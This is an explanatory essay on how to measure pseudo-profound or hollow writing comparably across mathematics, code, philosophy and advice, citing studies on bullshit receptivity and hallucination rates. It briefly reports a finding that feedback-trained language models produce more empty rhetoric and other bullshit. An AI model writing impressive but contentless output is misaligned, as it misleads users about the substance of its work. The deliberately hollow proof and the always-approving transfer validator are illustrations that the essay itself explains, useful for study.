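# Measuring pseudo-profundity comparably across mathematics, code, philosophy and advice

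## What pseudo-profundity is and what a comparable rate needs

A passage is pseudo-profound when it seems deep but says much less than it seems to. Psychologists began studying pseudo-profundity in the 2010s, mostly in short inspirational sentences, and philosophers had already been arguing about bullshit, a closely related idea, for decades. It also occurs in technical writing, where a proof or a computer program can look careful but accomplish almost nothing. People want to compare its frequency across fields mainly to learn whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce more of it where answers are hard to check.

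Four invented passages, one each from mathematics, code, philosophy and advice, illustrate the range. The mathematics passage is a proof that concerns a standard theorem of analysis.

> Theorem. Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Proof. Since the sequence is bounded, its terms cannot escape to infinity, so they must accumulate. Choose a subsequence along which this accumulation takes place. By construction it converges, which completes the proof.

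The code approves or rejects a bank transfer, and comes with two tests.

```python
def validate_transfer(amount, balance):
    """Check a transfer against the account's integrity rules."""
    record = {"amount": amount, "balance": balance}
    valid = True
    for field in record:
        if record[field] is None:
            valid = False
    return valid

def test_ordinary_transfer():
    assert validate_transfer(50, 100)

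def test_large_transfer():
    assert validate_transfer(9000, 10000)
```

The philosophical paragraph is about the self, and the advice is for someone thinking of leaving a job.

> To ask what the self is, is already to stand in relation to the one who asks. The self is therefore neither a thing nor the absence of a thing, but the opening in which thinghood first becomes a question. We do not have a self; we are had by the having.

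> Before you decide, get clear on what matters most to you. The right choice is the one that aligns with your values, and growth begins where comfort ends. Trust the process, but stay honest about whether the process is serving you.

The theorem is true, and a textbook proof usually halves an interval repeatedly, each time keeping a half that contains infinitely many terms. The invented proof skips that work, because "they must accumulate" only restates the theorem. The function checks only that two numbers are present, so it approves a transfer of 500 from an account holding 100. Neither test tries a transfer that should fail. A reader would struggle to say what disagreeing with the paragraph on the self would mean. The career advice applies equally to someone who should resign tomorrow and someone who should stay for ten years.

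### Apparent depth and delivered content

Apparent depth is how deep, rigorous or insightful a passage seems to a reader who does not check it. Delivered content is what remains after someone clarifies the passage, checks it, and removes repetition and truisms. A passage is hollow when it has high apparent depth but little delivered content. The equivalent term for proofs and code is hollow rigor, which means that an argument or program has a careful form but lacks the work that form implies.

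Hollow writing is easy to confuse with writing that has some other fault. Falsehood is one. "Every continuous function has a slope somewhere" is false, but it says something definite, and Karl Weierstrass refuted it in 1872 with a continuous function that has no slope anywhere. A sentence like that belongs in a count of errors, separate from the hollow ones. (A passage can of course be both wrong and hollow.)

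Obscurity is harder to distinguish from pseudo-profundity, because obscure and hollow passages may look identical on a first reading. Almost no one can follow a page of research in algebraic geometry, but a specialist can unpack it into definitions and lemmas that let others see its content. The only way to tell such a page from the paragraph on the self is to try to unpack it.

Trivial writing has little meaning and does not seem to have more. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) contrasted mundane sentences such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" with strings of buzzwords such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". They also scrambled the buzzwords into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", which they classed as mere nonsense. The grammar of the unscrambled version leads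 a reader to expect a meaning.

Finally, badly written text can still have substance. A bug report full of typos may name the exact line that crashes. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, counts repeated and inflated patterns but does not measure truth, reasoning or usefulness, so a model could score badly on it even if every answer made a solid point.

### The speaker or the text

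The best-known account of bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988), locates its essence in the speaker's "indifference to how things really are". A liar pays attention to the truth in order to lead others away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and may say something true by chance. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can match the real thing exactly and still be wrong because of how it was made. His main example is an anecdote in which Fania Pascal, recovering from an operation, tells Ludwig Wittgenstein that she feels like a run-over dog, and he replies in disgust that she doesn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes Wittgenstein to be complaining that she wasn't even trying to get the description right.

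In *Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen replied that Frankfurt's definition covers only one kind of bullshit. He called that definition "activity-centered" and added an "output-centered" one, which places the fault in the words, whatever the speaker had in mind. The fault that interested him most was obscurity that nobody can clear up. Under the output-centered definition, people who sincerely believe and repeat bullshit are still uttering it, and a speaker who doesn't care about truth may still say something sensible.

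Pennycook and colleagues also define their subject by its output, as something that "implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth", and they built a scale of people's receptivity to it. They open with Frankfurt, but a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics objected that his account and theirs would classify some statements differently. The post's example was Deepak Chopra, whose tweets supplied buzzwords for the psychologists' test sentences. He might care deeply whether what he says is true, in which case his statements could fit their definition but not Frankfurt's.

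Measuring the rate of pseudo-profundity in texts requires defining it by the output, because judges can see the passage but not the writer's state of mind. If the label depended on that state, two identical paragraphs would need different labels when one author was sincere and the other indifferent, and judges could not tell which was which by reading them.

The speaker-based definition has a further problem with machine-written text, which is that it may apply to all of it. Sparrow and Flenady, whose work *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses, apply Frankfurt's term to the text of generative AI as a whole. If they are right, the rate is 100% in every field and there is nothing to compare. The rate would also stay at 100% through the change that *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports, in which training models on human feedback increased every kind of bullshit it measured, including "empty rhetoric".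 A defender of Frankfurt can argue that "bullshit", like "lie", should describe something a speaker does, which is a fair reason to keep his sense for questions of blame but does not help someone counting passages.

### The parts of a rate

A hollow rate is the share of passages in a stated sample, counted in a stated unit, that seem deep but deliver little content. Reporting one requires four choices: the unit (a sentence, a claim, a proof step or a whole answer), the sample of prompts used to produce the texts, the threshold at which a passage counts as hollow, and the judge who applies it.

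The choice of unit alone can greatly change the rate. If ten answers contain ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are hollow, the rate per claim is 10%. If an answer counts as hollow when it contains at least one hollow claim, the rate per answer is 10% when a single answer contains all ten hollow claims, but 100% when every answer contains one.

Length has a similar effect. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being hollow, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one hollow claim with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 41% for advice with five claims and 88% for a proof with twenty. Mathematics would appear about twice as hollow as advice, even though each claim is equally likely to be hollow in both.

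Real data behave this way too. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied hallucinations, here meaning claims that the reference material does not support. Hallucination is a different fault from hollowness, but the arithmetic of units is the same. They analyzed eight systems that look up legal text before they answer, on questions about the European data-protection regulation (GDPR) and about a national civil code. For a system that pairs keyword search with the model GPT-4, the figures are these:

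| Measure | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| Unsupported claims, average share per answer | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Unsupported claims, share of all claims pooled | about 3.1% | about 2.8% |

Counted by answer, the system does twice as badly on the GDPR as on the civil code. On the claim rate that Das and colleagues report, it does worse on the civil code, and three of the eight systems show the same reversal. Those claim rates come with standard deviations across answers, which suggests that they average each answer's share of unsupported claims. The last row instead divides all the unsupported claims by all the claims, using the paper's counts, and the system again does slightly worse on the GDPR. The two claim rates can differ because averaging gives a short answer as much weight as a long one,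 and one unsupported claim is a larger share of a short answer.

Converting a rate from one unit to another is also risky, because errors cluster. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real conversations, and in 40.8% of the 400 dialogues containing those exchanges. With two exchanges per dialogue, randomly scattered errors would have affected about 53% of dialogues.

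The sample of prompts needs the same care. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety document for two ChatGPT models, OpenAI reports factual errors on prompts it selected because its models are most likely to fail on them, and warns that the values do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. A study of pseudo-profundity could introduce a less obvious bias by comparing philosophy prompts about the meaning of existence with mathematics prompts from a first-year exercise sheet.

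The sample should also include refusals. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, and found that the share of requests yielding no usable code ranged from 1.27% for one model to 31.51% for another. If a model declines 30 of 100 requests and invents a package in 14 of the other 70, its rate is 14% of all requests and 20% of those it answered.

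Changing the threshold for calling a passage hollow can by itself reverse which field has the higher rate. Suppose five mathematics passages score 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7 out of ten for content, and five equally impressive philosophy passages score 3, 3, 3, 7 and 7. If "hollow" means a score below 2, the rate is 40% for mathematics and 0% for philosophy. If it means a score below 4, the rate is still 40% for mathematics but 60% for philosophy. Published figures often change the threshold and the unit together. In OpenAI's four-model chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 made slightly fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but had more responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The reversal could have come from counting responses instead of claims, or from counting only major errors.

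The definition of hollowness calls for two judges, one for apparent depth and one for delivered content. Someone who has just analyzed a proof line by line can no longer report how it struck an unprepared reader, and the unprepared reader cannot say what the proof delivers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? It Depends on Who's Judging* (2026) compared pairs of machine-written stories. Across 60 pairs, people's overall preference within a pair correlated at −0.59 with the difference in average sentence length. A reader swayed by sentence length may still be a good judge of apparent depth, which is a matter of impressions, but would be a poor judge of delivered content.

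### Where a difference between fields can come from

Suppose a study fixes all four choices and finds 38% of philosophy passages hollow, against 22% of mathematics passages. The gap may come from the texts, the judges or the fields' standards, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

A higher measured rate of hollow passages in philosophy than in mathematics could mean that models write more hollow philosophy, or it could come from the judges. Suppose each field has 100 passages, 20 of them hollow, and its judge catches 18 of those 20. The mathematics judge also flags 4 of the 80 sound passages by mistake, for a total of 22. The philosophy judge mistakenly flags 20 of the 80, for a total of 38. The difference in mistaken flags accounts for the whole gap.

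Standards are harder to define. Mathematicians let an author write "by a standard argument" and leave the reader to supply it, though the phrase itself contains little information. Philosophers accept a paragraph that opens a question without closing it. A friend giving advice may repeat what everyone knows because the listener needs to hear it again. A judge who expects every sentence of philosophy to advance a derivation will find many passages hollow. Judging each field by its own expectations avoids that unfairness, but "hollow" then means something different in each of the two rates being compared. Sampling ten thousand more passages would narrow the margin of error but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

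Existing comparisons across fields already have this problem. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in law, research, medicine and coding, and averaged the four results into one figure for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a hallucination rate of 85.6% in medicine and 25.7% in coding. In medicine, the study counted claims, and a claim failed if its citation was wrong or the cited source did not support it. In coding, it counted whole responses, and a response failed if it contained a package, import or function call that does not exist. Fan and colleagues had a sensible reason for switching units, because a function defined elsewhere in the program looks nonexistent to a judge who sees only the call.

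Counting by response instead of by claim cannot explain why the coding figure came out so much lower. If one of a response's five function calls is bad, the whole response fails but only a fifth of its claims do, so counting by claim would have lowered the figure further. The difference in standards could explain a good part of the gap, though, because backing every medical detail with a source is much more demanding than calling only functions that exist.

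## Tests for whether a passage is empty

Judging how much content a passage has requires a procedure that others can repeat. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several, all of which involve changing the passage and examining the result. A judge can restate it, deny it, separate its possible meanings, shorten it, or move it to a different subject. This section uses two of the invented lines as test cases: "We do not have a self; we are had by the having" and "The right choice is the one that aligns with your values".

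### Clarification

A text is unclarifiable, in Cohen's sense, if no clear rewrite of it is recognizable as a version of the original. To test for this, one person rewrites the passage in plain words, and another, preferably someone who accepts the original, decides whether the rewrite makes the same claim. The passage passes if they arrive at a plain version that both agree makes the same claim.

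The advice passes easily because "choose the option that best fits what you care about" makes the same claim. The sentence about the self could mean that nobody owns a self, and that the habit of calling experiences "mine" creates the impression of one, which is close to a view David Hume held. It could also mean that people who chase possessions end up controlled by them. These rewrites have almost nothing in common, and nothing in the surrounding paragraph favors either. The sentence fails unless its author can pick one and show how the words express it.

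Cohen points out that a perfectly clear sentence can still leave it unclear why anyone should take it to support the next one. The invented proof about bounded sequences has this problem, though its sentences are easy to read. If a helpful judge supplies the missing step, the judge has written the proof. Readers can also supply what a philosophical text lacks. Cohen says the way to defend Hegel against a charge of bullshit is to show that his words, "resourcefully construed", make sense, but a sufficiently resourceful reader can do that for a great many texts. One safeguard is to have several people clarify the passage independently. If their versions agree, the content probably came from the passage.

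A judge can also mistake a difficult passage for an empty one. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied to Cohen that Cohen refuses to define "clear", and that a text may seem obscure at first because it is original and complex. This is a serious problem for a test with a time limit, since failing to clarify a page of algebraic geometry in an hour mostly shows that an hour was too short. A comparison across fields therefore needs judges with enough expertise and time for the material.

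The test is still worth using, for a reason Cohen takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. Academics who aim at profundity can see that their clear sentences are not profound, and clarifying their obscure ones would often show that those are not profound either. They can safely go on thinking a sentence profound only if nobody can clarify it.

### Negation

Cohen also offers a quicker check, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" makes no difference to how plausible a text is, the text is unclear. A researcher can apply this by asking readers to rate the plausibility of both the original and its denial, scattered among other sentences so that the pair is hard to spot. A gap near zero between the two ratings is evidence that the passage is unclear.

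Writing a fair denial takes some care. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a study of language models, requires among other things that a negated sentence make clear what it denies and that it deny the whole proposition, not just part of it. "The right choice is not the one that aligns with your values" meets both requirements, and most people would find it much less plausible than the original. The advice therefore passes again, but only because it is close to a truism, and the denial of a truism nearly always sounds wrong. The sentence about the self makes two claims, so it is better to test them separately. Most readers would react differently to "We have a self" and "We do not have a self", but few would have any view on whether we are had by the having.

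Sound but controversial claims do badly on this test if the researcher compares a claim's average rating with that of its denial. Suppose ten philosophers rate the thesis that numbers exist independently of human minds. Five give it 6 out of 7 and its denial 2, and the other five do the reverse. Both statements average 4, just as they would if all ten had found them meaningless and chosen the middle of the scale. Researchers can avoid this by taking the absolute difference between each reader's two ratings before averaging. The controversial thesis then scores 4, and one that every reader found meaningless scores 0. This method is also closer to Cohen's reasoning, which concerns whether an individual reader has grasped a statement.

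Readers may find a sentence and its denial equally plausible because they don't know which is true. "The number of grains of sand in the Sahara is even" is a clear sentence, but its denial is exactly as plausible. Cohen's claim that equal plausibility is sufficient for unclarity therefore seems too strong. He might answer that someone who understands the sentence would still react differently to its denial, for example by drawing different conclusions from it. In practice, a judge who finds little or no difference in plausibility should also ask what would settle which is true. Anyone can say that counting the grains would settle the question about the sand, even though nobody will ever count them.

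The physicist Niels Bohr thought that some deep statements ought to fail a test that rejects any statement whose opposite also seems true. In a 1949 line quoted in the Niels Bohr Archive's *Some Niels Bohr quotations*, he repeats an old saying that "deep truths" are "statements in which the opposite also contains deep truth". Taken at face value, this would excuse almost any empty sentence, but it is a reasonable defense if the author can explain how the statement and its opposite are each true.

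### Disambiguation

Some sentences seem deep because they have two meanings, one true but trivial and the other false but important if it were true. A careless listener hears the sentence as both true and important. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a sentence a "deepity", a word he credits to Joseph Weizenbaum's daughter. *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (The Dish, 2013) reprints his example, "Love is just a word". It is trivially true that "love" is a word. It would be astonishing if love itself were a word, but it isn't.

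The judge lists the plausible readings of a passage and marks each as true or false, and as trivial or important. A passage fails if no reading is both true and important. The career advice fails. If "right" means "best by your own standards", the advice is trivial because it is true by definition. If "right" means morally right, the advice is false, because it implies that a thief who values other people's money is right to steal it.

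When authors define their own terms, a reader can test a passage almost mechanically by replacing each term with its definition. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) does this with Michel Foucault, who wrote that the political question is "truth itself" but also explained "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition throughout the passage, only fairly ordinary remarks about social institutions remain. He considers the objection that Foucault was proposing a theory of truth, not redefining the word. He argues that such a theory would be false, because it would make any socially produced belief true, including the belief that the sun goes around the earth. If the objection is correct, the passage would be mistaken rather than empty.

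Almost any sentence has a trivial reading that is easy to find. "Moving clocks run slow" could be a complaint about badly made watches, but it also has a striking reading, which is a consequence of relativity and is true. The judge therefore has to check the striking reading, not just notice that a trivial one exists. This is often possible in physics or mathematics, but it is harder with a philosophical claim such as "We do not have a self". The trivial reading is that a self is not a possession like a coat, and the striking one is that there are no selves at all, which some philosophers defend and others reject. Two competent judges could reach opposite verdicts on the sentence because they disagree about the self.

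### Condensation

Another test is to reduce a passage to its main idea and have people rate it again. If the rating falls sharply, much of the original rating depended on the elaboration.

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic originality scores for full answers with scores for the same answers cut down to their core idea. The answers came from a standard creativity exercise, in which people think of unusual uses for a shoe and a fork. In Italian, 81 psychology students gave 1,265 answers and ChatGPT-4o gave 3,548 across 81 separate chats. Two trained people rated the originality of the full answers from 1 to 5. So did ChatGPT-4o, using the same instructions, and two specialized scoring systems, OCSAI and CLAUS. The three automatic systems then scored the shortened answers. The researchers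 also divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half.

| Rater | Author | Full answer | Core idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| ChatGPT-4o | More creative students | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Less creative students | 2.37 | 2.04 |
| OCSAI | ChatGPT-4o | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| CLAUS | ChatGPT-4o | 3.31 | 3.02 |
| Trained people | ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | not rated |

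When ChatGPT-4o judged full answers, it rated its own above those of both groups of students. Once the answers were condensed to their core ideas, it rated its own well below those of the more creative students and level with those of the rest. The size of the drop depended heavily on the judge, as OCSAI's average score for ChatGPT-4o's answers fell by only 0.1. The human raters never scored the core ideas, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have rated ChatGPT-4o's lower.

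A lower rating after condensation does not prove that the removed words were empty. Domanti and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer from an earlier study, a "Portable Zen Garden" made by filling a shoe with sand and adding pebbles and a toothpick rake. Condensation leaves only the name and removes the instructions someone would need to make the garden. Mathematics is an extreme case, because shortening a proof to its main idea may leave only the theorem.

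Wording can also affect ratings when length barely changes. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) reports that people judged rhyming sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be more accurate than versions with the same meaning but no rhyme ("alcohol unmasks"). A good condensation study would therefore include a version that is reworded but not shortened. Cutting the self sentence to "There is no self" would remove both its wordplay and its second clause, and either loss could cause a drop in its rating. Shortening the advice to "Follow your values" removes almost none of its meaning.

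### Substitution

The last test applies a passage to a different person or subject and checks whether it works just as well. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes the best-known demonstration. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

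Before learning of the trick, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Thirty-eight students accepted the one about being self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted only 5 statements and still gave the questionnaire a 4 as a test of personality. Forer concluded that people make mistakes more easily when they evaluate a whole sketch than when they evaluate its statements one at a time.

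Three weeks after Forer had revealed the trick, 32 of the students wrote down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Sixteen had originally given it a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. Forer attributed this to wounded self-esteem. Whatever the cause, researchers should collect ratings of apparent depth before readers learn a passage's result on any test.

Forer's experiment had no comparison group with individually written sketches, so it does not show how much better a specific description would have done. A matching test would provide that comparison. Suppose ten people with different problems each receive advice, and a researcher removes the names and asks each person to pick out their own. If they succeed about one time in ten, as they would by guessing, the advice is interchangeable. People given advice like "The right choice is the one that aligns with your values" would do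 no better than guessing.

General advice can fail a test for emptiness and still be useful. "Back up your files" applies to anyone with a computer, but it is worth saying because many people don't do it. *Proverbial Economies* (Shapin, 2001) defends proverbs on related grounds. It argues that people use proverbs to influence particular decisions, and that the scholars who have long dismissed them as vague and contradictory wrongly treat them as general propositions about the world. "Look before you leap" does conflict with "He who hesitates is lost", but it can be excellent advice for someone about to sign a lease without reading it. A judge should therefore see the question along with the answer, and check whether the advice would change what anyone does.

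In philosophy and mathematics, authors want their claims to hold generally, so the test is to replace the subject matter. "We do not have a language; we are had by the having" sounds about as deep as the original, which suggests that the original depends little on anything specific to selves. The invented proof does even worse on this test. Suppose its theorem were about rational numbers (fractions) and required the limit to be a fraction too. The theorem would then be false, because the sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... approaches the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. Every sentence of the proof would still read just as well, so the proof never used the property of the real numbers that makes the theorem true.

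The choice of test can change a comparison between fields. Clarification alone would make the philosophical sentence hollow and the advice sound, whereas substitution would make both hollow. A study that used clarification for philosophy and substitution for advice could not tell a difference between the fields from a difference between the tests. All five can be adapted to all four fields:

| Test | Mathematics | Code | Philosophy | Advice |
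|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Can a reader expand each step without inventing the argument? | Can a reader state what the program does, and does that match its description? | Does a plain restatement make the same claim? | Can the listener say what to do next? |
| Negation | Does the argument still seem to work if one step is false? | Do the tests still pass after someone reverses a condition? | Does each reader react differently to the denial? | Would the opposite advice sound equally wise? |
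| Disambiguation | Does the proof establish the stated theorem or only a weaker one? | Does "validate" mean applying the rules or only finding a value? | Is any reading both true and important? | Is the advice more than true by definition? |
| Condensation | What remains without the restatements? | What remains without the lines that have no effect? | How deep does the bare thesis seem? | How helpful does the bare instruction seem? |
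| Substitution | Would the same words "prove" a false theorem? | Do the tests pass if the function approves everything? | Does the sentence work with a different key noun? | Does it suit someone in the opposite situation? |

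## Rating scales from psychology

The five tests examine what a passage delivers, but measuring how deep it seems requires asking readers. The best-known instrument for this is the Bullshit Receptivity Scale, which Pennycook and colleagues built to find out which people are most impressed by nonsense. Its scores therefore describe readers, and anyone who wants to score texts has to adapt it.

### The receptivity scale

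The scale's ten sentences come from two websites that generate mock wisdom by putting randomly chosen buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One site takes its words from Deepak Chopra's tweets, and the other from a list of profound-sounding terms that its creator compiled. Typical results are "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Nobody meant anything by these sentences, so the researchers could treat them as empty without analyzing each one. (A critic named Dalton objected that some might have meaning for a Buddhist, and they replied that bullshit is still bullshit when a reader finds it profound.)

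Participants read that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound". The instructions asked them to think about what each statement might mean and then rate it as 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) or 5 (very profound). A person's receptivity is the average of these ratings. The format encourages generous ratings, because it implies that every statement might mean something and four of the five labels describe a statement as at least somewhat profound.

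Pennycook and colleagues ran four studies, with these average ratings:

| Study | Participants | Random buzzwords | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 online workers | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 online workers | 2.72 (pooled with tweets) | pooled | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 online workers | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

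In the first study, 18% of the students rated the random sentences below 2 on average, and 27% rated them above 3. Students who did better on a vocabulary test, or on word problems with tempting wrong answers, tended to rate them lower (correlations of −.37 and −.33). The second study added real tweets by Chopra, picked by the researchers for their vagueness. People who rated the random sentences highly also tended to rate the tweets highly, with a correlation of .88, so the random sentences are a good stand-in for at least one kind of writing that people publish.

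These two studies did not show whether the people who gave high ratings had failed to notice that the sentences were nonsense or just rated everything highly. The third study therefore mixed in ten motivational quotations, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence", and ten mundane statements, such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music". Ratings of the quotations show whether a skeptical reader also rejects sayings with a clear meaning, and ratings of the mundane statements show whether a generous reader will call almost anything profound.

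Participants gave mundane statements a rating of 1 in 80% of cases, but 22 of the 114 rated them high enough to be statistical outliers. These 22 also rated the nonsense higher than the other participants did, and they scored lower on a test of reasoning.

### Receptivity and discrimination

Receptivity is how highly a person rates nonsense. Discrimination is how well the person's ratings separate nonsense from real content. Someone who gives nonsense a 4 and good quotations a 5 is more receptive than someone who gives everything a 2, but also discriminates better.

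People who rate nonsense highly also tend to rate genuine statements highly. Pennycook and colleagues found correlations of .38 and .43 between ratings of nonsense and of quotations in their last two studies. *Finding meaning in the clouds* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) reports .49 and .43 in two experiments on whether people who see patterns in randomness are also more receptive to nonsense. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio* (Pfattheicher and Schindler, 2016) reports .52 between nonsense and "mundane" statements. But its example of a mundane statement, "A wet person does not fear the rain", comes from the original set of motivational quotations, and the average rating of 3.16 also fits the quotations much better than the mundane statements. The .52 is therefore probably also a correlation between ratings of nonsense and of quotations.

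A high receptivity score may therefore reflect a tendency to rate all statements generously. The studies by Pennycook and colleagues give some evidence of this. In the fourth, people who reasoned better gave lower ratings to nonsense (a correlation of −.21), but also slightly lower ratings to the quotations (−.14). Each person's average rating for quotations minus their average for nonsense shows how well they separated the two. This difference correlated with reasoning at .23 in the third study but only .10 in the fourth, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is thus less certain that better reasoners separate quotations from nonsense more sharply than that they rate nonsense lower.

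Some people may rate nonsense highly because they rate every sentence generously. One way to rule this out is to find an outcome that ratings of nonsense and ratings of genuine sentences predict in opposite directions, since generous rating would shift both in the same direction. Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, asked 1,015 Swedish adults to rate how "meaningful and worth considering" they found seven nonsense sentences and seven genuine ones, from 1 to 6. The two ratings correlated at only .21. Participants could later answer extra questions to earn a small donation for charity. Those who agreed had tended to rate the genuine sentences higher (.23) and the nonsense lower (−.21).

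Attention could produce the same pattern, because someone who clicks without reading will rate both kinds of sentence alike. People who spent longer on the survey rated genuine sentences higher and nonsense lower. Erlandsson and colleagues found that their result mostly held after they adjusted for time, although volunteering made the survey longer. Attention could also distort comparisons between fields, since readers who are tired by the end of a long proof may seem worse at judging mathematics than they are.

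The choice of genuine statements also matters. The quotations use plain words, whereas the nonsense uses New Age vocabulary, so a reader who dislikes that vocabulary will seem good at telling the two apart. Familiarity with Chopra may have had this effect in the second study, where participants who had heard of him rated the random sentences 2.3 on average, compared with 2.6 for the other participants. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense and genuine statements should match more closely.

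### Scientific nonsense

In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) ran the most direct test of whether receptivity extends from one field to another. They replaced the central words of ten physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary, producing phrases like "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon", and used ten real laws for comparison. These real and fake statements match more closely than quotations and buzzwords do, because they share a style and a technical vocabulary.

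Across three studies, 1,948 Americans rated the fake laws for truthfulness and the New Age nonsense for profundity, both from 1 to 5. The two ratings had a correlation of .60, although the researchers had expected them to be unrelated or negatively related. Evans and colleagues cite a similar correlation from Čavojová, Brezina and Jurkovič, who compared New Age nonsense with empty statements about health, relationships, economics and politics.

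A habit of agreeing with whatever a survey presents can explain little of the .60 correlation between the two ratings. Evans and colleagues measured that habit with a personality questionnaire in their second study, and it correlated with the ratings at only .18 and .16. The product of those figures, about .03, is roughly how much of the .60 the habit could account for. People may also be generous toward impressive statements in particular, which is harder to rule out because a personality questionnaire might not detect it.

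Ratings of the real laws give a better check. Participants' ratings of New Age nonsense correlated at .59 with their ratings of fake physics laws and at .34 with their ratings of real ones. Generosity alone would have led people who liked the nonsense to rate real and fake laws about equally favorably. The difference suggests a weakness for nonsense in addition to generosity, although some participants may have recognized real laws from school, which would also lower the second correlation.

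Receptivity in the two fields is related but not identical. Evans and colleagues compared a statistical model with a single trait behind all the ratings to one with two correlated traits, one for each kind of nonsense. On the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is the best possible score, the two-trait model reached .95 and the single-trait model .81. However, participants rated one set for truth and the other for profundity. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the different questions, and the model cannot separate that effect from a difference between fields.

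The participants rated real physics laws as only slightly more truthful than fake ones, with averages of 3.01 and 2.75 in the two studies that included both. In the third study, people who answered more of seven basic science questions correctly did not rate the fake laws lower by a statistically significant amount.

The full-sample averages for the two kinds of nonsense are also close, at 2.63 for fake physics and 2.75 for New Age sentences. This doesn't show that the two are about equally convincing, because a 3 means different things on the two scales. It means "fairly profound" on the profundity scale, but on the truthfulness scale it is the midpoint between "not at all" and "very", which someone can sensibly choose when they have no idea whether a statement about thermodynamics is true.

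Using the same question for both fields would not have solved the problem. In a separate check, 200 people rated how profound and how scientific the statements sounded:

| Statements | Sounds profound | Sounds scientific |
|---|---|---|
| New Age nonsense | 3.68 | 2.15 |
| Fake physics | 1.93 | 4.59 |

Researchers who measured apparent depth only by asking about profundity would conclude that fake physics impresses almost nobody. Business jargon also impresses people in its own way. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*, describes a scale by the psychologist Shane Littrell on which working adults rate the "business savvy" of corporate statements. Littrell warns against using any one receptivity scale for every purpose, since someone who laughs at talk of vibrational energies may be impressed by jargon at work.

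The equivalent questions for the four fields might be how rigorous a proof seems, how thorough a program seems, how profound a philosophical passage seems and how insightful a piece of advice seems. The raw average ratings would not be comparable across fields, but a researcher could compare each passage with reference texts from its own field that readers have rated on the same question.

Littrell's work also shows how the selection of items can make readers seem better at spotting empty text than they are. He mixed real quotations from executives with machine-assembled jargon, and according to the website Chuniversiteit, many people could hardly tell the two apart for six of the statements. He left those six out of the analysis and found a significant difference between the remaining quotations and jargon. Dropping such items is reasonable when building a reliable personality scale, but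 it would bias a measure of how well readers spot empty text.

### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory can measure discrimination separately from generosity. Suppose a judge labels passages as hollow or sound, and the researcher knows the right answers. Let *H* be the share of hollow passages that the judge calls hollow (the true positive rate), and let *F* be the share of sound passages that the judge calls hollow (1 minus the true negative rate).

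The theory assumes that each passage gives the judge some impression of hollowness. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for hollow passages and another, equally wide, for sound ones. The judge calls a passage hollow when the impression exceeds a certain cutoff. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the cutoff's distance from the point halfway between them:

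d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

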